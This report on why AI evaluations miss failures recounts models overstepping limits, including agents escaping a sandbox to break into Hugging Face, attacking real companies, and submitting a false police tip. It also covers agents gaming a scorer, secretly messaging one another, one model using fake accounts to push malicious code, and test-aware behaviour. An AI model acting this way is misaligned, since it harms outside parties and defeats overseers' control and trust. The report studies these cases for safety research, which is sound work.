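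A much blunter edit did stop the model from continuing with its original approach in every rerun. The researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22 per cent of reruns, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing instead.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that it should deal only with the systems named in its task. The effect wore off quickly:

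| Turns taken by the model since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a rule that appears only in the opening instructions may have little influence by the end, a problem that a short test would miss.

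Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model continued to interact with the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced that to 23 per cent, and most of those cases involved only reading data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who asked only whether the model knew its target was real would have been wrongly reassured.

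An internal research model similar in ability to Mythos 5 changed its behaviour in response to statements about what was real, provided they appeared in its own reasoning. In the original run, it stopped after recognising a real company, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It always stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they inserted one saying that the internet was simulated.

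These experiments are better evidence about a model's beliefs than its own explanation, because they test whether changing a stated belief changes an action. One weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that each rerun begins partway through a session, often after the model has misbehaved, and that history may encourage it to continue.

### Simulating the incidents from the beginning

Anthropic therefore also built new tests that started from scratch. An automated evaluator gave models a hacking exercise on a realistic simulated internet, and they could solve it only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside party's system.

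Mythos 5 did this in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did it in 31 and 33 per cent. Those rates are a large improvement on Mythos 5, which was unusually bad, but they are higher than the rates for two older models, Opus 4.6 (21 per cent) and Opus 4.7 (22 per cent). Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 per cent.

Anthropic doubts how much these percentages show about real use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also thinks its evaluator probably raised the rates by trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic doesn't know how often models face impossible tasks or unclear permissions in real use.

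The difficulty is easier to see if the rate of harm is split into parts:

P(harm) = P(fake) × P(harm | fake) + P(real) × P(harm | real)

Here "fake" means that the model concludes its surroundings are simulated, whether or not they are, and "real" means that it doesn't. P(harm | fake) is the probability that the model does something harmful after reaching that conclusion. The last term of the sum was zero for the newer models, because they did no severe harm without calling their surroundings fake.

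If a model calls a simulation fake 60 per cent of the time and then does harm in half of those runs, the test gives a harm rate of 30 per cent. If the same model mistakes the real internet for a simulation only 4 per cent of the time, the rate there would be 2 per cent. But if it explains away evidence that a system is real as persistently as Mythos 5 did, the real rate could be much closer to 30. The simulation can't settle which rate is right, because the model never encounters a real system in it.

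Simulations are more useful for finding out what a model does once it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 called their surroundings fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and that they did severe harm less often when they called them fake. The second result is more encouraging because it depends less on how convincing the simulation was.

Anthropic thinks a harmful action in a simulation is a concern even when the model has correctly worked out that nobody can get hurt, because models may not be able to tell reliably whether their surroundings are real. Many of the company's training exercises are simulations, and it suggests that this may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

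In another simulation, based loosely on the incident in which OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that the simulation can reveal the tendency in a model that has it, but not that the test would work on a model that was trying to hide the tendency.

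### Better training or better detection of tests?

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of a different incident, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, compares the two analyses. Both organisations found that newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

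The best evidence for the training explanation comes from an experiment in Anthropic's September assessment. Researchers took a snapshot of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment exercises. In one type of exercise, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The researchers then compared this model with the finished Mythos 5, which came from the same snapshot.

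A grader scored the models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the snapshot averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8. Anthropic had a few early exercises of this kind when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the released version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake.

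Both versions came from the same snapshot, so the extra training probably caused the lower score. But the scores came from simulated scenarios. The exercises could have made the model more honest about evidence, or better at recognising scenarios in which researchers look for dishonesty, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

AISI's evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In a long session, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 attacked a software project and added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could not affect anyone, and separately asked it about the attack.

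With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. With 16 facts, it still attacked in every run. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. In Anthropic's experiment, a single clear line had stopped the model from continuing with its original plan. Some of the difference may be because the two experiments covered different incidents, and because Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result while AISI's facts were part of a long summary.

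Tests that ask a model what it would do, or whether an action is acceptable, can mislead about how it will act. Six of the seven models in AISI's comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The six included Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newer models that had improved on Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

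The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 more often wrote that someone might be evaluating its alignment. Models that wrote this generally did not attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

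In Anthropic's simulation, by contrast, models that recognised a fake environment were more likely to do harm. The two findings are compatible because evaluation awareness covers two different conclusions. A model that concludes nobody in the scenario is real may feel free to attack, while one that concludes its behaviour is being checked has a reason not to. If a test records only whether a model noticed the simulation, these opposite effects could cancel out and the test would show no effect on behaviour.

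The training and awareness explanations could also both be true, since the same training could make a model more careful and better at recognising alignment tests. Evaluators can try to separate them by looking only at runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test. OpenAI did this with Astra's simulated coding tasks and still found fewer serious actions than with the previous model. But this method depends on the model's written output showing when it has recognised a test, and Mythos 5's output did not always show this.

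Newer models do not always behave better in tests. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) Because Astra is very good at recognising simulations, this could mean that it is more dangerous than its predecessors or that it more often realised nobody would get hurt.

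Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model writes that it is in one. They point to the July incident and to models that write that they are in a simulation during real use. This approach will cause some false alarms, and a developer may delay a model that would have been harmless in production. Ignoring such behaviour seems riskier for an agent with real tools, because Mythos 5 also wrote that nothing was real while it was attacking real people.

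## Which failures appear only in production?

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can pass every test and then fail in production. The tests may have been too small, or the developer may have misread the results. The system that customers use may differ from the one that was tested. The model and its users may also change each other over weeks of conversation, and few tests last long enough to show this. Developers could in principle have found most of the failures below before release, but people recognised them only in production.

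### Rare failures and the rule of three

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in 100,000, and its maker runs 10,000 test conversations in staging. The chance of seeing the error at least once is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300,000 conversations. In production, at 10 million conversations a day, the chatbot would recommend a dangerous dose about 100 times a day.

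| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 | 10 |

The third column uses the rule of three, which says that a team that sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is one in 3,333, so the live service could still have 3,000 failures a day.

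This assumes that the failure is as likely in staging as in production. If the chatbot gets the dose wrong only for patients who take more than 20 medicines, and no test patient does, more test conversations won't reveal the problem.

Testers also tend to give a model each prompt only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each once, using its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

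The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. The researchers estimated that the same model had about a one in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When they asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28 per cent. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, but none was meant as an attack, and a popular service will receive all of them.

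### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A developer can get more out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this a prompt's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both got a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. If users send n prompts and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one failure is:

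1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger service will receive worse prompts than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that these extremes grow in a fairly regular way. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n:

−ln p(n) ≈ C ÷ nᵏ

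The researchers estimate C and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, then extend the curve to larger values of n. For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. The value of −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, it reaches 5.2 at one prompt in 10,000 and 3.9 at one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6 and 2 per cent. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about once in every 50 attempts, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

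Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough forecast is still much more useful than a test that found no failures.

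Researchers have tested the method only under fairly easy conditions. The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot's deployment can be larger than its test by a far greater factor. The test prompts also came from the same source as the simulated deployment's prompts, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas, because calculating it takes little compute. This measurement misses the many other ways a model could word the same recipe.

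Angell and colleagues criticise that shortcut and propose a way to measure how often a model gives harmful replies, however they are worded. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful replies from that version, and correct for how much more likely it was to produce them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

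In *Predicting rare LLM failures*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure failures in the blends where they are common, and extrapolate to estimate the original model's failure rate. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer runs than repeatedly testing the original. They also suggest that the regular curve in the 2025 work may reflect the spread of prompts in a dataset more than a model's replies in any one situation.

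The most thorough check of this family of methods is *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026). It uses the example of a model with extra training in writing secure code. The model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures before or after the extra training, so they can't show whether the training helped. Measuring that directly takes a few hundred thousand runs. With about 1,000 graded runs of an amplified model, plus an ungraded scan that takes little compute, the researchers could estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts.

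These later methods need access to a model's internals or its full word probabilities, which customers of a commercial model don't have. The methods can also go wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and replies. It repeatedly keeps the prompts that led to the most extreme behaviour, searches near them for worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of each step. Three steps that each keep the worst tenth would reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers used the method to study excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. But software assembles the prompts from word fragments, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

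Rarity therefore no longer prevents a developer from finding a failure before release, provided the developer already knows what to look for. None of these methods would lead a developer to look for something as odd as calculator hacking.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

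OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, and the model learns to write replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

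Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

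The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Experts had noticed something before the release, so this was hardly a failure that only production could reveal. OpenAI also ran an A/B test in production, with real users, and it gave the wrong answer. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake, because the test measured what people liked, and people often like flattery.

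OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The new rule on testers' judgement may be difficult to apply, because experienced testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often their doubts are right.

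### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

Even when tests measure a model accurately, infrastructure faults can change what customers receive. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes them in unusual detail.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected | Started | First fix or rollback |
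|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August | 4 September |

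Anthropic reports the share of traffic affected only for the routing error. At first, it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An error in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. Even at 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 independently routed requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of at least one error. The actual errors clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others.

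A tester's chance of finding the routing error also depended on which service they used. On Google's cloud service, the error affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so by the rule of three, a tester would have needed to send at least 750,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and canary releases did not catch the faults in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely reflected the problem. The compiler fault was especially hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

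The faults did not come from a new model, so a company that tests only when it releases one would have had no reason to test. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. The postmortem is about quality and reports no safety failures. But a model's refusals pass through the same infrastructure as its other replies, so a similar fault could weaken them without any change to the model.

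### The Llama 4 that Meta didn't release

With Llama 4, the tested model itself differed from the one released for download. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' replies. The experimental version came second, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version that people could download.

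LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version of Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customised model gave long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that puts it in 32nd place.

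A company can also make its results look better by choosing which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and explains that a few companies could test privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score will appear to have made progress, even though the difference is due to chance.

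Safety results, like popularity rankings, apply only to the version of the model that was evaluated. In this case, outsiders could check whether the versions differed because Meta had published the released model for anyone to run. Customers who can reach a model only through a company's servers usually have to trust the company to give them the version in the test report.

### Conversations that change the user

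Real users may come to trust a chatbot, tell it more, and change their minds because of its replies. Their next messages reflect those changes, and the chatbot responds to them in turn. Red teaming may miss this because a red team can send thousands of messages without believing anything the chatbot says.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm connected with chatbots. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, used a language model to label all the messages, and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another.

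More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 16 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, long conversations may weaken a model's safeguards, or people who are already deeply involved may talk for longer.

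The researchers chose these people because they had come to harm, so the results can't show how common such harm is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that, from an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean thousands of such conversations daily. But the figure describes potential for harm, and most of those users may have come away with their beliefs unchanged.

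In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for this and related harms rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who was giving feedback might explain it. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI misjudged GPT-4o partly because of the same preference. In its first statement on that update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

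Even a rational user can be led into a false belief by a chatbot that agrees too readily. Suppose someone thinks an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being right and treats each agreeable reply as modest evidence for it, 1.5 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. After ten such replies, they should be about 94 per cent sure. If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, they have learned nothing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which this can happen to perfectly rational users even after they are warned that chatbots flatter. It can also happen when the chatbot never states a falsehood, because it can still choose which truths to mention. The model shows that such spirals are possible but doesn't estimate how often they happen to real people.

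Developers can test for parts of this process before release, for instance by having another language model play a user who grows more attached over hundreds of messages. But someone has to decide how quickly the simulated user's beliefs change, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

### What production hides

Failures can be harder to see in production than in staging, even when they happen every day, because few of the people affected report them. If 100 users a day receive dangerous medical advice and 2 per cent of them complain, the company gets two complaints a day among thousands about slow replies and forgotten passwords. Anthropic had reports of worse replies from early August 2025 but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month. Users can even give positive feedback on a failure when the failure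 is sycophancy.

Privacy rules make it harder to follow up the reports that do arrive. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback, and says this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they could not follow a person's beliefs over several months. Moore and colleagues could follow people for longer because the participants or their families had handed over the logs. So far, the research shows either how often failures occur or how they develop in one person over time, but not both.

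*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), reports that these difficulties are widespread. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and also reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained that there were no agreed standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do when something looked wrong. One observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which presumably favours dramatic failures over common ones. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how many failures go unnoticed, but people who do this work for a living have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

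Failures in production can also be hard to spot because nobody may know the right answer. When a red team uploads a fake receipt to an online shop's staging system, it knows the refund agent should refuse. When a real customer says a lamp arrived broken, the log of a correct refund looks the same as the log of a successful fraud. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer who then gives up, the log shows a short, polite conversation with no complaint.

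Companies can use automated monitors to search for failures, but when failures are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a service with 10 million conversations and 100 real failures a day, it would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 40 full-time reviewers. Rao and colleagues cite a similar worry that human reviewers can't keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

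To learn what the monitor misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, and the rule of three applies to that sample too. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the monitor could still be missing as many as 10,000 a day.

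## How much harm can a test do when it reaches live systems?

When a refund agent fails in production, the shop that owns the system loses money. In 2026, however, models under test acted on systems belonging to outsiders who did not know about the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have publicly reported damage consisting mainly of stolen credentials, exposed records and cleanup work. They have reported no injuries or large financial losses, though some of the models had enough access to do far more harm than they did.

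The tests reached outsiders for different reasons. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, and they broke out. Anthropic thought its models had no internet connection, but they did. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. So if one of these cases supports an argument for or against isolated testing, the other two may not.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that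 OpenAI hosted on its own network.

Agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about, and then entered Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

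Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Its staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack commands. The staff then used a model they could run themselves. The intruding agents were not restricted in this way because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards.

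Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into four accounts on four other online services. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages inside Artifactory, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to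 collect information for the others.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' effort in attacking Hugging Face seemed to be aimed at learning how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI had thought they were trying to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face's systems could not have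 raised their scores.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They acknowledge that Sol made mistakes, and they could not rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

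### Anthropic's unnoticed internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs.

All three cases came from tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

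Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic considered the most serious impact. The name of the fictional company it had to attack matched a real company's web address, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic adds in its September assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

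A test that releases something to the public can harm people whom neither the testers nor the model intended to affect. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security tools removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials and used them to enter its database, though it did not know the company existed when it published the package.

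An internal research model caused the third incident. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broken into outside systems. Although Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, it suggests that a test should give an agent a way to stop and report a problem.

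The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. In a separate review of recent internal tests, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company found that models had exploited various faults in its sandboxes, but none of the faults had led to a break-in to an outside system.

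### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, with the internet connected and the suppliers' hacking filters off.

In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a sustained attempt by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people to run malicious files.

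The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though some of the actions had a limited effect on real systems. It also admits that several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's alertness, more than any technical barrier, stopped them. An agent that wrote to 50 maintainers might have found one who was less alert because they were tired or in a hurry.

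AISI's case differs from OpenAI's because no agent broke out of the sandbox and the internet connection worked as AISI intended. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

### Forms on real websites

The incidents described so far all began with a task that told a model to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, most of which took little or no hacking skill. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used outside services to get around the limits of its own web tool. It also ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judges that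 the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

One of them involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, was assigned to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the police department's website on unsolved murders. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there indicating it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

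The tip went into the spam folder, so the harm was small. If a detective had followed it up, the tip could have wasted days of work and raised a family's hopes. Haiku 4.5 could send it without any unusual ability because the "submit" button worked and nobody had restricted the task to safe pages.

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

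### How long the testers took to notice

| Test | Outside activity began | Tester noticed | What alerted the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | An alert about its own network |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
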